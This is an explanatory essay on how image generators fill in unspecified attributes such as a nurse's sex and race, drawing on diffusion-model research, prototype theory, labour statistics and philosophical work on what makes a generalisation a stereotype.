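# Prototypes and stereotypes in what image generators depict by default

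## How an image generator fills in what the prompt leaves open

A text-to-image model, or image generator, is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. When a user types "a nurse", it returns what looks like a photograph of a person who does not exist. This person has a face, an age, a skin colour, clothes and a setting, none of which the prompt specified.

### From prompt to picture

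On this point, researchers have most closely studied diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise. First, a text encoder, itself a neural network, converts the prompt into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the words for the rest of the system. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) covers both common encoder designs. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, has an encoder in the style of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. SANA, a newer model, uses a large language model instead.

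Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, give a compact account of the next stage. During training, the system compresses a real image into a smaller array of numbers, $z_0$, and mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into it:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, the image's share of the mixture shrinks and the noise's share grows. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy array, the step number and the vectors for the caption. Generation reverses the process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the array, and the program removes some of it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went through 28 such steps in these experiments. After the last step, a decoder expands the array into a full-size image.

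The program makes each picture from the prompt's vectors, which are the same every time anyone enters that prompt, and from starting noise, which is different each time. If the prompt is "a photo of flowers", the colour of the flowers depends on the noise and on what the network learned from its training pictures. Zaleska and colleagues call these outcomes "implicit decisions". The phrase is handy but a little misleading, because no component of the program chooses the colour, which comes from the same arithmetic as the petals.

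Yamamoto and colleagues also looked at when such details become settled. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture using only the diffusion model's internal activity at step 6, 13 or 21. Some questions were about details the prompt specified, such as what a person is repairing (a bicycle), and others were about details it omitted, such as the colour of the letter in an image of "capital letter a". Accuracy hardly changed between steps for the specified details but tended to rise for the omitted ones. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while clothing, hair and colours became much more readable later. A correct answer at step 6 is good evidence that the information was there by then, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it was absent, since the language model may have failed to read it.

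There is also tentative evidence about where in the network an unspecified attribute takes shape. Zaleska and colleagues generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them by gender, and trained simple classifiers to predict the label from each layer's activity. The classifiers did better after self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information, than after cross-attention layers, where the prompt's vectors come in. This is consistent with the idea that an unspecified person's gender emerges as the parts of the image become consistent with one another, rather than simply coming from the text.

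According to the Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*, OpenAI has confirmed that its 4o image generator is autoregressive rather than diffusion-based. It produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it, much as a language model produces text. Chance therefore enters with each piece, rather than all at once in the starting noise as in diffusion. One prompt can still yield many different pictures, some far more often than others.

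In many products, the user's prompt passes through another model before it reaches the image generator. *Image generation*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, explains that when a language model calls the image tool, it automatically revises the prompt first. In the page's example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is "warm, heartwarming". It also puts the scarf on the otter, although the original wording could mean that the cat is wearing it.

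A later edition of OpenAI's *Image generation* shows two routes to the same image model, gpt-image-2.5-sunburst. A developer can send it a prompt directly, or can have a language model, gpt-6-astra in the example, call it as a tool. The same two words, "a nurse", may therefore reach the image model as two words or as a paragraph, and any claim about what "the model" shows by default has to specify the route. (What such rewriting does to the mix of people is a separate, empirical matter.)

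### What a sentence can omit and a picture cannot

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) observe in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that any description of reasonable length leaves out much visual information. A description of a carpet, for example, usually doesn't say where the light is coming from. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a knife or something like it but doesn't mention one. An image of a man counting money in a car needs particular banknotes and a steering wheel on the left or right, and both depend on the country.

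English grammar does not require a writer to give the gender of a person in a scene, so "a boss addressing workers" is a complete and natural phrase that leaves the boss's gender open. A photograph of the same scene has to show the boss's body and face. Hutchinson and colleagues expected models to fill in the gender using correlations in their training data, and so to often depict the boss as a man.

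An *underspecified prompt* leaves open an attribute the image must show. Practically every prompt is underspecified in some respect, though it may specify other attributes. *T-DIG* (2026), a paper on adding variety to generated images, gives the example "a red chair beside a table", which specifies the chair's colour but not the table's. *T-DIG* adds that a detail still counts as specified when the images get it wrong. A blue chair is therefore an error, whereas a blue table is one of many permissible outcomes. Likewise, "a male nurse" specifies the sex but leaves the age, skin colour and uniform open.

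An image can sometimes be as vague as its prompt. Hutchinson and colleagues call this approach "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out". Ideally, the image would be consistent with every situation the text is consistent with, and no others. A stick figure comes close, but it is no use to someone who wanted a photograph. A nurse seen from behind reveals less than a portrait would, but still has visible hair, hands and a build. In the alternative, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a varied set of images that covers the possible readings. Asked for "a boss", it would show many different people. Hutchinson and colleagues regard this as the more workable approach wherever a product can return several images, though a designer can combine the two. They acknowledge, but leave open, the question of which range of possibilities the set should cover.

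*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) describes the same behaviour less forgivingly. It uses the term "attribute hallucination" for cases where models, instead of "staying neutral", assign a colour, gender, style or mood that the user never mentioned. Its examples are a doctor who is consistently a man in a white coat and a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white. This definition is too broad because it covers any attribute that the prompt does not imply. By that standard, every photograph of a doctor would count as a hallucination, since no face is neutral. The examples are troubling because models make the same choices repeatedly, since a single image of a male doctor would be unremarkable.

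### The default distribution

We should therefore examine a large batch of pictures from one prompt. A model's *default distribution* is the share of those pictures that show each value of an open attribute. We write q(a | prompt) for the share that show attribute value a. If q(woman | "a nurse") = 0.9, nine in ten of the pictures show a woman.

A researcher can estimate how often a generator depicts each value of an attribute the prompt leaves open by running the prompt many times with fresh noise, labeling each image, and counting. The values must be mutually exclusive and cover every image counted, so that their shares add up to 1. The batch must also be large enough, since an estimate near 0.9 from 100 images has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

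Labelling the people in generated images is harder than counting them, because nobody can ask them their gender or race. Naik and Nushi (2023) therefore recorded perceived attributes in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, one of the earlier studies of how these models depict occupations. They used two genders and seven racial categories, and noted that the gender categories leave out non-binary people and the racial categories divide what is often a continuum. A figure for q(woman | "a nurse") thus reflects how human raters or a classifier labelled the images.

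The exact wording of the prompt matters as well. Naik and Nushi wrote "a portrait of a…" for one model and "a photo of a…" for another, because each gave clearer faces with its own phrase. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, deal with wording by averaging. They take n underspecified prompts that mention the same concept and compute, in the notation used here,

$$\bar{q}(a \mid \text{concept}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q(a \mid \text{prompt}_i)$$

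For each concept, Rassin and colleagues wrote three ordinary prompts and three strange ones, and generated 100 images from each. "A cookie during Christmas festivities" might reasonably produce a tree-shaped cookie. "A cookie in a volcano crater" doesn't suggest any shape, so if the cookie is still round, the roundness is probably associated with the concept rather than the scene. A vision-language model then answered questions such as "What is the shape of the cookie?" In a check on 1,000 images, its answers matched the majority of human raters 90.2% of the time. When one value appears almost every time, such as "round" for 98% of cookies, the researchers call this a "default behavior".

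They summarize each distribution by its entropy divided by the maximum possible entropy. The result is 0 when all the images show the same value and 1 when the images divide evenly among the values. This is a good measure of variety, but the nurse example will show why it does not measure correctness.

A model with a lopsided default may still be able to produce other things. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a model does by default from what it can do on request by comparing prompts such as "The dog plays in the grass", which leaves the colour open, with "The brown dog plays in the grass", which states it. One older diffusion model varied the colour of its refrigerators little when the prompt left colour out, but could draw them in different colours when asked. Some attributes show the reverse pattern, appearing often by default but rarely when a prompt asks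 for them. The researchers tested only everyday objects and filtered out prompts about people, because their work does not address how varied depictions of people should be.

### A nurse

The prompt "a nurse" makes that normative question hard to avoid. The generator has to fill in what the nurse is wearing (scrubs, a tunic, a white dress and cap), whether a stethoscope or a drip is in view, what the nurse is doing, and whether the place is a ward, a clinic or someone's home. It also has to fill in the nurse's apparent sex, age and skin colour. The diffusion process handles all of these in the same way, as details missing from the text that the picture must contain.

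In 2025 the United States had about 3.5 million employed registered nurses, of whom 87.3% were women. By race, 70.6% were White, 16.0% Black and 10.6% Asian; 10.0% were Hispanic or Latino, a category that overlaps with the others. The median age was 42.3. These are the current official figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* and the occupational tables published with it. The 2025 averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection. A hundred pictures of nurses in the same proportion would include about 13 men, but in 2023 Naik and Nushi found that an early version of Stable Diffusion drew almost no men as nurses.

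Even this figure depends on who counts as a nurse, because the everyday word "nurse" covers more people than the licensed occupation "registered nurse." Among licensed practical and vocational nurses, a separate category in the same tables, 89.9% were women, about the same share as among registered nurses, but 28.6% were Black, compared with 16.0% of registered nurses. Among nursing assistants, whom a viewer might easily take for nurses in a picture, 86.9% were women and 39.3% were Black.

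The entropy score doesn't help decide what a model ought to do with such numbers. With two values for sex, a default that matched registered nurses exactly, at 87.3% women, would score about 0.55, and so would a default of 87.3% men. An even split would score a perfect 1, even though it would be far from the workforce's actual makeup.

A *prototype* is a summary of a category as a set of weighted features that people use to judge how typical a member is. Psychologists have several ways of measuring those weights. A *stereotype* is a generalisation that links a social group to a trait or role, such as women to nursing, and people disagree about what makes a stereotype objectionable. A generated picture of a woman in scrubs at a bedside could reflect a prototype, a stereotype or both, and a viewer can't tell which from the picture alone.

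When a prompt asks only for a nurse, the image generator has to choose the other details in the picture. We can ask which of these details belong to the idea of a nurse, which only reflect who holds the job, and how that difference should affect the default. We can't tell the two kinds apart by counting alone, because most nurses are women and most nurses look after patients.

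## What makes a member typical of its category

A definition is one way to separate what makes someone a nurse from what is merely common among nurses. On the classical view of concepts, a category has a list of conditions that every member meets and that nothing else meets in full. For registered nurses, the list would include holding a nursing licence but not being a woman, because men hold licences too. Membership is then all or nothing, and no licensed nurse is a better example of a nurse than any other.

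In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, gathered evidence that everyday categories have more structure than a list of conditions for membership, which she summarised in *Principles of Categorization*. People largely agree about *typicality*, or how good an example of a category something is, even when they disagree about where the category ends. They are quicker to confirm that typical members belong, and children learn those members earlier. In the sentence "Twenty or so birds often perch on the telephone wires", replacing "birds" with "sparrows" sounds natural, but replacing it with "turkeys" sounds ridiculous. A list of conditions that all birds meet equally doesn't explain these differences.

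In 1983 Armstrong and colleagues found that people consider some members more typical than others even in well-defined categories, such as odd numbers, so differences in typicality don't prove that definitions are useless. A licence may well determine who is legally a nurse, while something else determines which nurse comes to mind. A default picture depends more on which nurse comes to mind.

Rosch called talk of "the prototype" of a natural category "a convenient grammatical fiction", because the data consist of judgments that some members are better examples than others. The definition of a prototype as a summary of weighted features is one theory of what underlies those judgments. An image generator asked for a nurse has to depict a particular one, so it can't just rank nurses by how typical they are.

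### Family resemblance

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that overlapping similarities, like those among relatives, can hold a category together even if its members don't share a definition. For example, if four items have the features AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares a feature with another item, but no feature is common to all four. This pattern is called *family resemblance*. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that an item is typical to the extent that it shares features with other members of its category and lacks features of neighbouring categories. They tested both parts of this proposal in six experiments.

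In the first, 400 students listed the attributes of everyday things, with a minute and a half for each. The 120 things came from six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with 20 from each. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the weights for each item:

$$F(x) = \sum_{a \in A(x)} n_a$$

Here A(x) is the set of attributes of item x, and n_a is the number of items in the category with attribute a. A chair scores high if many other pieces of furniture share its attributes. Ranking items by this score closely matched ranking them by other people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

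Four of the categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and two had none. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a definition exists, even when they can't produce one, because the examples they think of first have a lot in common.

The second experiment tested overlap with other categories by asking another 400 students to name three categories for each item. The more typical an item was, the more clearly one category dominated their answers (correlations of 0.67 to 0.83). The third repeated the first with pictures of individual objects, such as 15 different cars, and correlations ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. In the fourth, the researchers counted how many attributes each picture shared with the nearest rival categories, which were sofas, stools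 and cushions for chairs, and trucks, buses and motorcycles for cars. More typical pictures shared fewer attributes with these rivals (correlations of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars).

None of this shows that shared features cause typicality, so Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings, in which no letter appeared in every string. In one version, students made an average of 2.4 errors learning the strings that shared the most letters with others in their category and 9.5 learning those that shared the fewest. They also ranked the first group as much better examples. The last experiment used strings that overlapped equally with their own category but to different degrees with a rival one. As overlap with the rival increased, errors rose from 7.1 to 12.6 and typicality fell. In these artificial categories, at least, differences in either kind of overlap were enough to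 make some members more typical than others.

People also agree less about category membership when an item is less typical. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students judge category membership for 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but for items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear line between members and nonmembers.

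Nursing assistants may be a borderline case for the everyday word "nurse". Including them would raise the proportion of nurses who are Black, since a much larger share of nursing assistants than of registered nurses are Black. The category's demographics therefore depend partly on a boundary that people may not draw consistently.

### Two ways to weigh a feature

*Cue validity* is the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature, P(category | feature). *Category validity* is the probability that a member of the category has the feature, P(feature | category). Rosch and Mervis described typicality as a function of the total cue validity of an item's features, because typical items have features that are common in the category and rare outside it.

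Suppose a town has 10,000 workers, of whom 200 are nurses. These counts are invented, though the share of women among the nurses is close to the real share.

| Feature | Nurses with it (of 200) | Other workers with it (of 9,800) | Category validity | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wears scrubs | 180 | 270 | 180/200 = 0.90 | 180/450 = 0.40 |
| Is a woman | 175 | 4,600 | 175/200 = 0.88 | 175/4,775 = 0.04 |

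Wearing scrubs and being a woman have almost equal category validity for nurses, but scrubs have about eleven times the cue validity because the town has many women who aren't nurses. This difference might seem to offer a way to separate the uniform from the demographics.

Scrubs are a useful cue only because the comparison is with the whole town. Suppose instead that the choice is between the 200 nurses and 100 hospital doctors, and that 90 of the doctors wear scrubs and 40 are women. The cue validity of scrubs is now 180/270, or 0.67, which is the same as the share of nurses in the combined group, so scrubs carry no information. The cue validity of being a woman is 175/215, or 0.81. In a hospital, sex is therefore a better guide than clothing to who is a nurse, although the work of a nurse hasn't changed. A picture meant to show a nurse rather than a doctor would gain more from showing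 a woman than from showing scrubs.

A generator given the prompt "a nurse" also has to go from the category to its features, which is the direction of category validity. The default share q(woman | "a nurse") has the same form as P(woman | nurse). Category validity is therefore the probability most relevant to generation, but it is nearly the same for being a woman as for wearing scrubs.

The score from the first experiment gives a similar result. Applied to the 200 nurses, it assigns a weight of 180 to scrubs, 20 to other clothes, 175 to being a woman and 25 to being a man. A woman in scrubs scores 355. A man in scrubs scores 205, and a woman in everyday clothes scores 195. By this measure the man in uniform is about as poor an example of a nurse as a woman dressed for the supermarket. A prototype built from frequencies alone will therefore give sex a large weight, because nothing in the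 calculation registers that patients depend on the nurse's work and not on the nurse's sex. (Psychologists have a separate measure, *centrality*, for how much else in a concept depends on a feature.)

Counting individual nurses stretches the original method somewhat. Rosch and Mervis mostly counted kinds of thing, such as chairs and sofas, and they cited unpublished work in which the frequency of items did not correlate with typicality. Their experiments with pictures of individual cars and lamps come closer, but two judges chose those pictures to span the range from best to worst example rather than sampling them at random.

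Rosch also described how people can know that two attributes go together but exaggerate the link, treating a feature of many members as a feature of all of them. For example, someone might go from "most nurses are women" to "all nurses are women". A generator that draws a woman every time it is asked for a nurse produces the same distortion, whatever the mechanism.

### Remembered examples

Exemplar theory does without the summary. On this account, people store particular members they have met and judge a new case by its similarity to them. Rosch listed this as one of several ways in which people might learn typicality, and her findings don't rule it out. In a simple version, typicality is the total similarity to all the stored examples:

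$$T(x) = \sum_{e \in C} s^{\,d(x,e)}$$

C is the set of stored members, d(x, e) is the number of features on which x and e differ, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each difference reduces their similarity.

Suppose someone remembers the town's 200 nurses as 157 women in scrubs, 18 women in other clothes, 23 men in scrubs and 2 men in other clothes. With s = 0.2, a woman in scrubs scores about 165 and a man in scrubs about 56. Typicality therefore still depends on demographics when memories replace the summary, because most of the memories are of women.

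Unlike a list of separate frequencies, exemplars preserve which features occur together and how members vary. A starched white cap belongs with a white dress and an old-fashioned ward, but a summary that stores each frequency separately could combine the cap with modern scrubs. The 25 men also remain in memory, so choosing a remembered nurse at random would yield a man one time in eight.

### Ideals

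Typicality can depend on what members are for as well as what they are like. In *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, Barsalou (1985) compared ordinary categories with categories that people form to serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. Similarity to other members predicted typicality in the ordinary categories but not in the goal-based ones. Similarity to an ideal predicted it in both, as did people's estimates of how often they met something as a member of the category. General familiarity predicted it in neither. A second experiment showed that both ideals and similarity to other members cause typicality, and that their relative influence can change with the context.

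An ideal needn't be common. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories* gives the example of diet food, for which the ideal is zero calories, although few foods reach it. Later researchers found that ideals also matter in social categories. Ideals for a nurse might include attentiveness and skill, and by those ideals a man who cares for patients well would be a better example than a woman who neglects them. Typicality would then depend more on what the role involves than on who usually does the job, though people's ideal of a nurse may itself include being a woman.

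Barsalou's results are consistent with people using an ideal in one context and an average in another. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) argue that people combine the two in the same judgment, so what seems normal is partly what is usual and partly what is good. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) describe this work and a follow-up by Bear and colleagues (2020), then repeat the experiments on language models.

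In the follow-up, 1,200 people saw 100 amounts of an invented activity, "flubbing", with a health grade for each amount. The first amount that came to mind when they were asked differed significantly from their own estimates of the average when the grades favoured high or low amounts, but not significantly when the grades favoured a middling amount.

People did something similar with real quantities. They put average television viewing at 3.38 hours a day and ideal viewing at 1.63, and the number that came to mind was 2.87. The number that came to mind was on the ideal side of the average for 28 of the 39 quantities and on the opposite side for the other 11, including cups of coffee and romantic partners. Among those 11, the widest gap in proportion to the average was for drinks consumed by a "frat bro" over a weekend: the average was 11.12, the ideal 6.63 and the number that came to mind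 15.64. A plausible reason is that people think heavy drinking sets the group apart, much as the most typical car is the one least like a truck. If so, contrast with other groups may sometimes outweigh both the average and the ideal when people think of a social group.

### The same blend in language models

Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hundred amounts of time spent on an invented hobby called "glubbing", with an average of about 45 hours and a grade for each amount. They asked it to estimate the average and to pick a sample amount. Its estimates of the average stayed close to 45 throughout. Its samples averaged 36.5 when low amounts got the best grades, 46.7 when high amounts did, and 44.95 when middle amounts did. With no grades or random grades, the samples did not shift significantly. The downward shift was several times as large as the upward one. Telling the model to avoid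 the bias did not remove it.

For familiar things the researchers asked about the average A, the ideal I and a sample S in separate prompts. For television, the three prompts asked for the average number of hours a person watches, the ideal number, and simply the number. They measured the shift as

$$\alpha = (A - S) \times \text{sign}(A - I)$$

which is positive when the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. Of 500 concepts, 444 gave usable answers with an ideal different from the average. GPT-4's sample fell on the ideal side for 304 of them, or 68%, where chance would give half.

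Part of that result could come from skewed distributions rather than ideals. Many quantities, such as lies told in a week, have a long upper tail, so most people fall below the average. When less is also better, a representative sample will usually fall on the ideal side of the average even if ideals have no influence. Skew can't explain a shift toward larger numbers, or the glubbing results, which changed with the grades alone. The glubbing experiment is therefore better evidence that ideals have an effect, and the 68% is better evidence of how widespread the pattern is than of its cause.

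The pattern appeared in nearly all the models tested, including ones without instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests. Tuning strengthened the pattern, raising the share on the ideal side from 61% to 72% for the smaller Llama 3 model and from 73% to 78% for the larger one. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers' web summary, does not settle where the ideals come from. The models tested are now several generations old.

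GPT-4's judgments of typicality also blended the average with the ideal. Following Bear and Knobe, Sivaprasad and colleagues used six short descriptions of each of eight things, including a teacher, a grandmother and a hospital, and had GPT-4 rate how average, ideal and prototypical each one was. In 39 of 46 cases, the prototypicality rating was shifted from the average rating toward the ideal. For example, a two-month tour of Europe with a private limousine scored 0 as an average vacation, 7 as an ideal one and 6.3 as a prototypical one.

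The prototypicality score should be interpreted carefully because one of the three questions it combines asks whether something is a "good example", which can mean either typical or excellent. GPT-4 gave a hospital with mountain views and a spa 5.5 as a good example but 2.5 as a prototypical one. Rosch and Mervis had tried to prevent this confusion by telling their raters that they might prefer to own a Pekinese and still think a retriever is a more typical dog.

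It is less clear whether models and people share the same ideals. For familiar quantities, Sivaprasad and colleagues report a correlation of −0.02 between the shifts in GPT-4's answers and in people's, and conclude that the underlying values differ. But in the data behind that comparison, GPT-4's sample for calories consumed in a day is 3.7, while its own average is 2,400. Answers like that look like errors, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence of different values. The ideals themselves are better evidence. GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal for 19 of the quantities, while people did so for only one. For example, people put the ideal share of high-school students who drink underage at about 14%, and GPT-4 put it at zero.

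More recent work points to a problem with the spread of the answers as well as their direction. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models can state a distribution but fail to reproduce it when they give one value at a time. The paper attributes this to "structurally degenerate" sampling, which shows in the scores the model gives to possible next words, and links it to instruction tuning. Human raters' preference for familiar answers, described in The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, may also narrow the range. A model that keeps returning one value could seem to favour the ideal if that value happened to fall on the same side of the average as the ideal, but chance alone would be unlikely to put it there for 304 of 444 concepts.

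All of these experiments used text, and most used numbers. They apply directly to pictures only when a language model rewrites the prompt first. They don't show whether an image model by itself leans toward ideal nurses.

### The average, the most common and the ideal nurse

"Show a typical nurse" could mean several things. An average makes sense for quantities such as age, and a nurse of about 42 would represent American registered nurses well in that respect. But no person can have an average sex or race, and blending the faces of 87 women and 13 men, for example, would produce a face that belongs to none of them.

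For such features a generator could show the most common value instead. Among registered nurses in the United States, 87.3% are women and 70.6% are White, so it would show a White woman. Between 58% and 71% of these nurses must be White women, depending on how the two groups overlap. A generator that always showed a White woman would leave out at least 29% of the profession. Each further feature, such as hair colour or build, narrows the group, so a nurse with the most common value of every feature may be quite rare.

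An ideal nurse would be attentive, competent and properly equipped, and could be of either sex. But ideals often include conventions. In the response-sampling experiments, GPT-4 rated a sweet-natured 70-year-old who knits and tells stories 7 out of 7 as an ideal grandmother, and a 55-year-old who goes to casinos and rock concerts and plays sports with her grandchildren 5.5. Its ideal nurse might well also have a particular age, figure and hairstyle.

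Exemplar theory suggests another approach, in which each picture shows one nurse drawn from the many who exist. No picture has to be average or ideal, and in a large batch about one in eight shows a man. But someone who asks for just one picture will still usually get a woman.

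## What makes a generalisation a stereotype

A picture of a woman in scrubs fits what most people know about nurses. Some viewers would also call it a stereotype, and whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by the word.

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used "stereotype" neutrally, to mean the conventional idea of what a kind of thing is like. Someone who doesn't know that tigers have stripes hasn't really learned the word "tiger", even though an albino tiger is still a tiger. A stereotype in this sense is close to what psychologists call a prototype. The stereotype of a nurse would include scrubs and patients, and hardly anyone would object to it.

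Social psychologists use "stereotype" for beliefs about groups of people, but they disagree about whether those beliefs have to be faulty. In 1935 Katz and Braly defined a stereotype as a fixed impression of a group that has very little to do with the facts. Lee Jussim, a psychologist at Rutgers University, uses the word for any set of beliefs about the attributes of a social group. The philosopher Erin Beeghly, in *What is a Stereotype?* (2015), also defends a neutral definition, which covers concepts of groups and the information people store with them. The main objection to a neutral definition is that it leaves out the common-sense idea that stereotyping is always wrong. But it lets us call "nurses are women" a stereotype before asking what, if anything, is wrong with it.

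### Nurses who are women and women who are nurses

"Nurses are women" is a claim about a role, while "women are nurses" is a claim about a group. In the invented town of 10,000 workers, 87.5% of the 200 nurses are women, but only 3.7% of the 4,775 women are nurses. These are the category validity and the cue validity of being a woman, and Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{woman}) = \frac{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{nurse}) \times P(\text{nurse})}{P(\text{woman})} = \frac{0.875 \times 0.02}{0.4775} = 0.037$$

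Few of the town's working women are nurses because only 2% of all its workers are. Even if women held all 200 nursing jobs, only about 4% of the town's working women would be nurses.

A researcher can't use pictures of "a nurse" to estimate P(nurse | woman), the probability that a woman is depicted as a nurse. That would require a prompt such as "a woman at work" and a count of how many of the women were nurses. A viewer who sees nine female nurses out of ten and concludes that nursing is what women do has mistaken P(woman | nurse) for P(nurse | woman).

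### Whether a stereotype has to be false

In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly rejects the common view that the problem with stereotypes is that they are false. One male nurse is enough to make "all nurses are women" false. But people usually say "nurses are women", without "all" or "most". Linguists call such sentences *generics* and disagree about what makes them true.

On Ariel Cohen's account, which Beeghly summarises, a generic can have two readings. The absolute reading is true if at least half the group has the property, and the relative reading is true if the property is more common in the group than outside it. "Nurses are women" is true on both. "Women are nurses" is false on the absolute reading, because only 3.7% of the town's working women are nurses, but true on the relative reading, because only 0.5% of men are. Two people who agree on these figures could therefore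 still disagree about whether the sentence is true.

Beeghly also uses *Nguyen v. INS* (2001) to show what can happen when a court assumes that stereotypes are false. The US Supreme Court was considering a law that made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for unmarried American mothers to pass their citizenship to a child born abroad. The plaintiff's lawyer argued that the law rested on gender stereotypes. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, answered that this was not a stereotype because mothers do have a better chance of forming a close bond with the child. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, wrote that a stereotype can have empirical support and even hold for most people. A bad result in court doesn't prove that a definition is wrong, but the case shows that if a stereotype has to be false, anyone with a favourable statistic can escape the charge of stereotyping.

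The philosopher Sally Haslanger defends part of the idea. A statement such as "women are submissive" may be true where men hold power, but Haslanger argues that someone who says it also conveys something false, namely that women are submissive by nature. Beeghly replies that listeners can't assume this about every speaker. In studies that asked parents and college students to explain differences between the sexes, both groups mentioned biology and upbringing but favoured upbringing. So a person can say that 87.3% of American registered nurses are women without adding that this is because women are naturally caring. A picture includes no explanation, so any explanation has to come from the viewer.

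### How accurate beliefs about groups are

A belief can also be right about the direction of a difference and wrong about its size. Someone who thinks that nearly all American registered nurses are women overestimates the share by about 12 percentage points. A generator's default distribution can be judged the same way.

Researchers disagree about whether people's beliefs about groups are generally exaggerated. Jussim, in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, points to more than 50 studies that compared such beliefs with the facts. In a typical study, students estimate the college graduation rates of five demographic groups, and the researcher correlates the class's average estimates with census figures. Nearly all the correlations based on people's average estimates exceed 0.50, as do about half of those based on one person's estimates. Fewer than 5% of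 all effects in social psychology are that large. Jussim also argues that beliefs about groups can't all be wrong, because then it would be wrong to believe that two groups differ and also wrong to believe that they don't.

This is strong evidence against the old view that stereotypes have almost nothing to do with reality, but weaker evidence against the view that they exaggerate real differences. Suppose women make up 87%, 50% and 13% of three occupations, and people believe the figures are 99%, 50% and 1%. The correlation is 1, although people overstate the gap between the first and last occupations by 24 percentage points. To detect this, researchers must measure the size of the errors too. Averaging over a class also cancels out many individual mistakes, which is probably one reason the results for individuals are weaker.

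The psychologists Bian and Cimpian make a different objection, that the studies measure the wrong kind of belief. The studies measure statistical beliefs, such as "87% of nurses are women", but people may rely more on generic ones, which are only loosely connected to numbers. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% do, and reject "books are paperbacks", although most are. And when people hear an unfamiliar generic, most assume it applies to more than 90% of the category. Bian and Cimpian also cite an experiment by Khemlani and colleagues (2012) on what people expect of a category member they haven't met. Accepting the generic predicted these expectations better than people's own percentage estimates did, with an effect 53% larger.

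Jussim answers that Bian and Cimpian have no data on how many stereotypes are generic, and that agreeing with "Alaska is cold" doesn't commit anyone to thinking that every day there is freezing. Both points are fair. Jussim also argues that if people thought in generics, their estimates would be almost unrelated to the facts. That doesn't follow, because Bian and Cimpian accept that people often know the statistics, but claim that they still use something else. A study that asks only for percentages can't test that claim.

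Jussim recognises two exceptions to the general pattern. Beliefs about national character are often inaccurate when researchers compare them with personality tests, and beliefs about political groups generally exaggerate real differences.

### How a small difference becomes a large one

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, offer a mathematical account of how exaggeration could arise. They start from an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that a trait is *representative* of a group if it is much more common there than in some comparison group:

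$$R(t) = \frac{P(t \mid G)}{P(t \mid -G)}$$

G is the group, −G is the comparison group and t is the trait. Representative traits come to mind first, so people give them too much weight. In one version of the model, the believed share is

$$P^{\text{st}}(t \mid G) = \frac{P(t \mid G)\, R(t)^{\theta}}{\sum_{s} P(s \mid G)\, R(s)^{\theta}}$$

where the sum runs over all the possible traits s, so that the believed shares still add up to 1. The number θ sets the strength of the distortion. When it is 0, beliefs are accurate.

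The model explains why people think of Floridians as old, although only about 17% of them are over 65. Far more are between 19 and 44, but the same is true in the rest of the United States, so that age range doesn't set Florida apart. The model also explains why people think of the Irish as red-haired, although only about 10% of them are.

The town's nurses show how large the effect can be. Nursing is representative of women compared with men, since R = 0.0366/0.0048, or about 7.7. For all other jobs together, R = 0.963/0.995, or about 0.97. If θ is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the believed share of women who are nurses is

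$$\frac{0.0366 \times 7.66}{0.0366 \times 7.66 + 0.963 \times 0.968} \approx 0.23$$

The same calculation for men swaps the two groups.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share who are nurses | 3.7% | 0.5% | 3.2 points |
| Believed share, with θ = 1 | 23.1% | 0.06% | 23.1 points |

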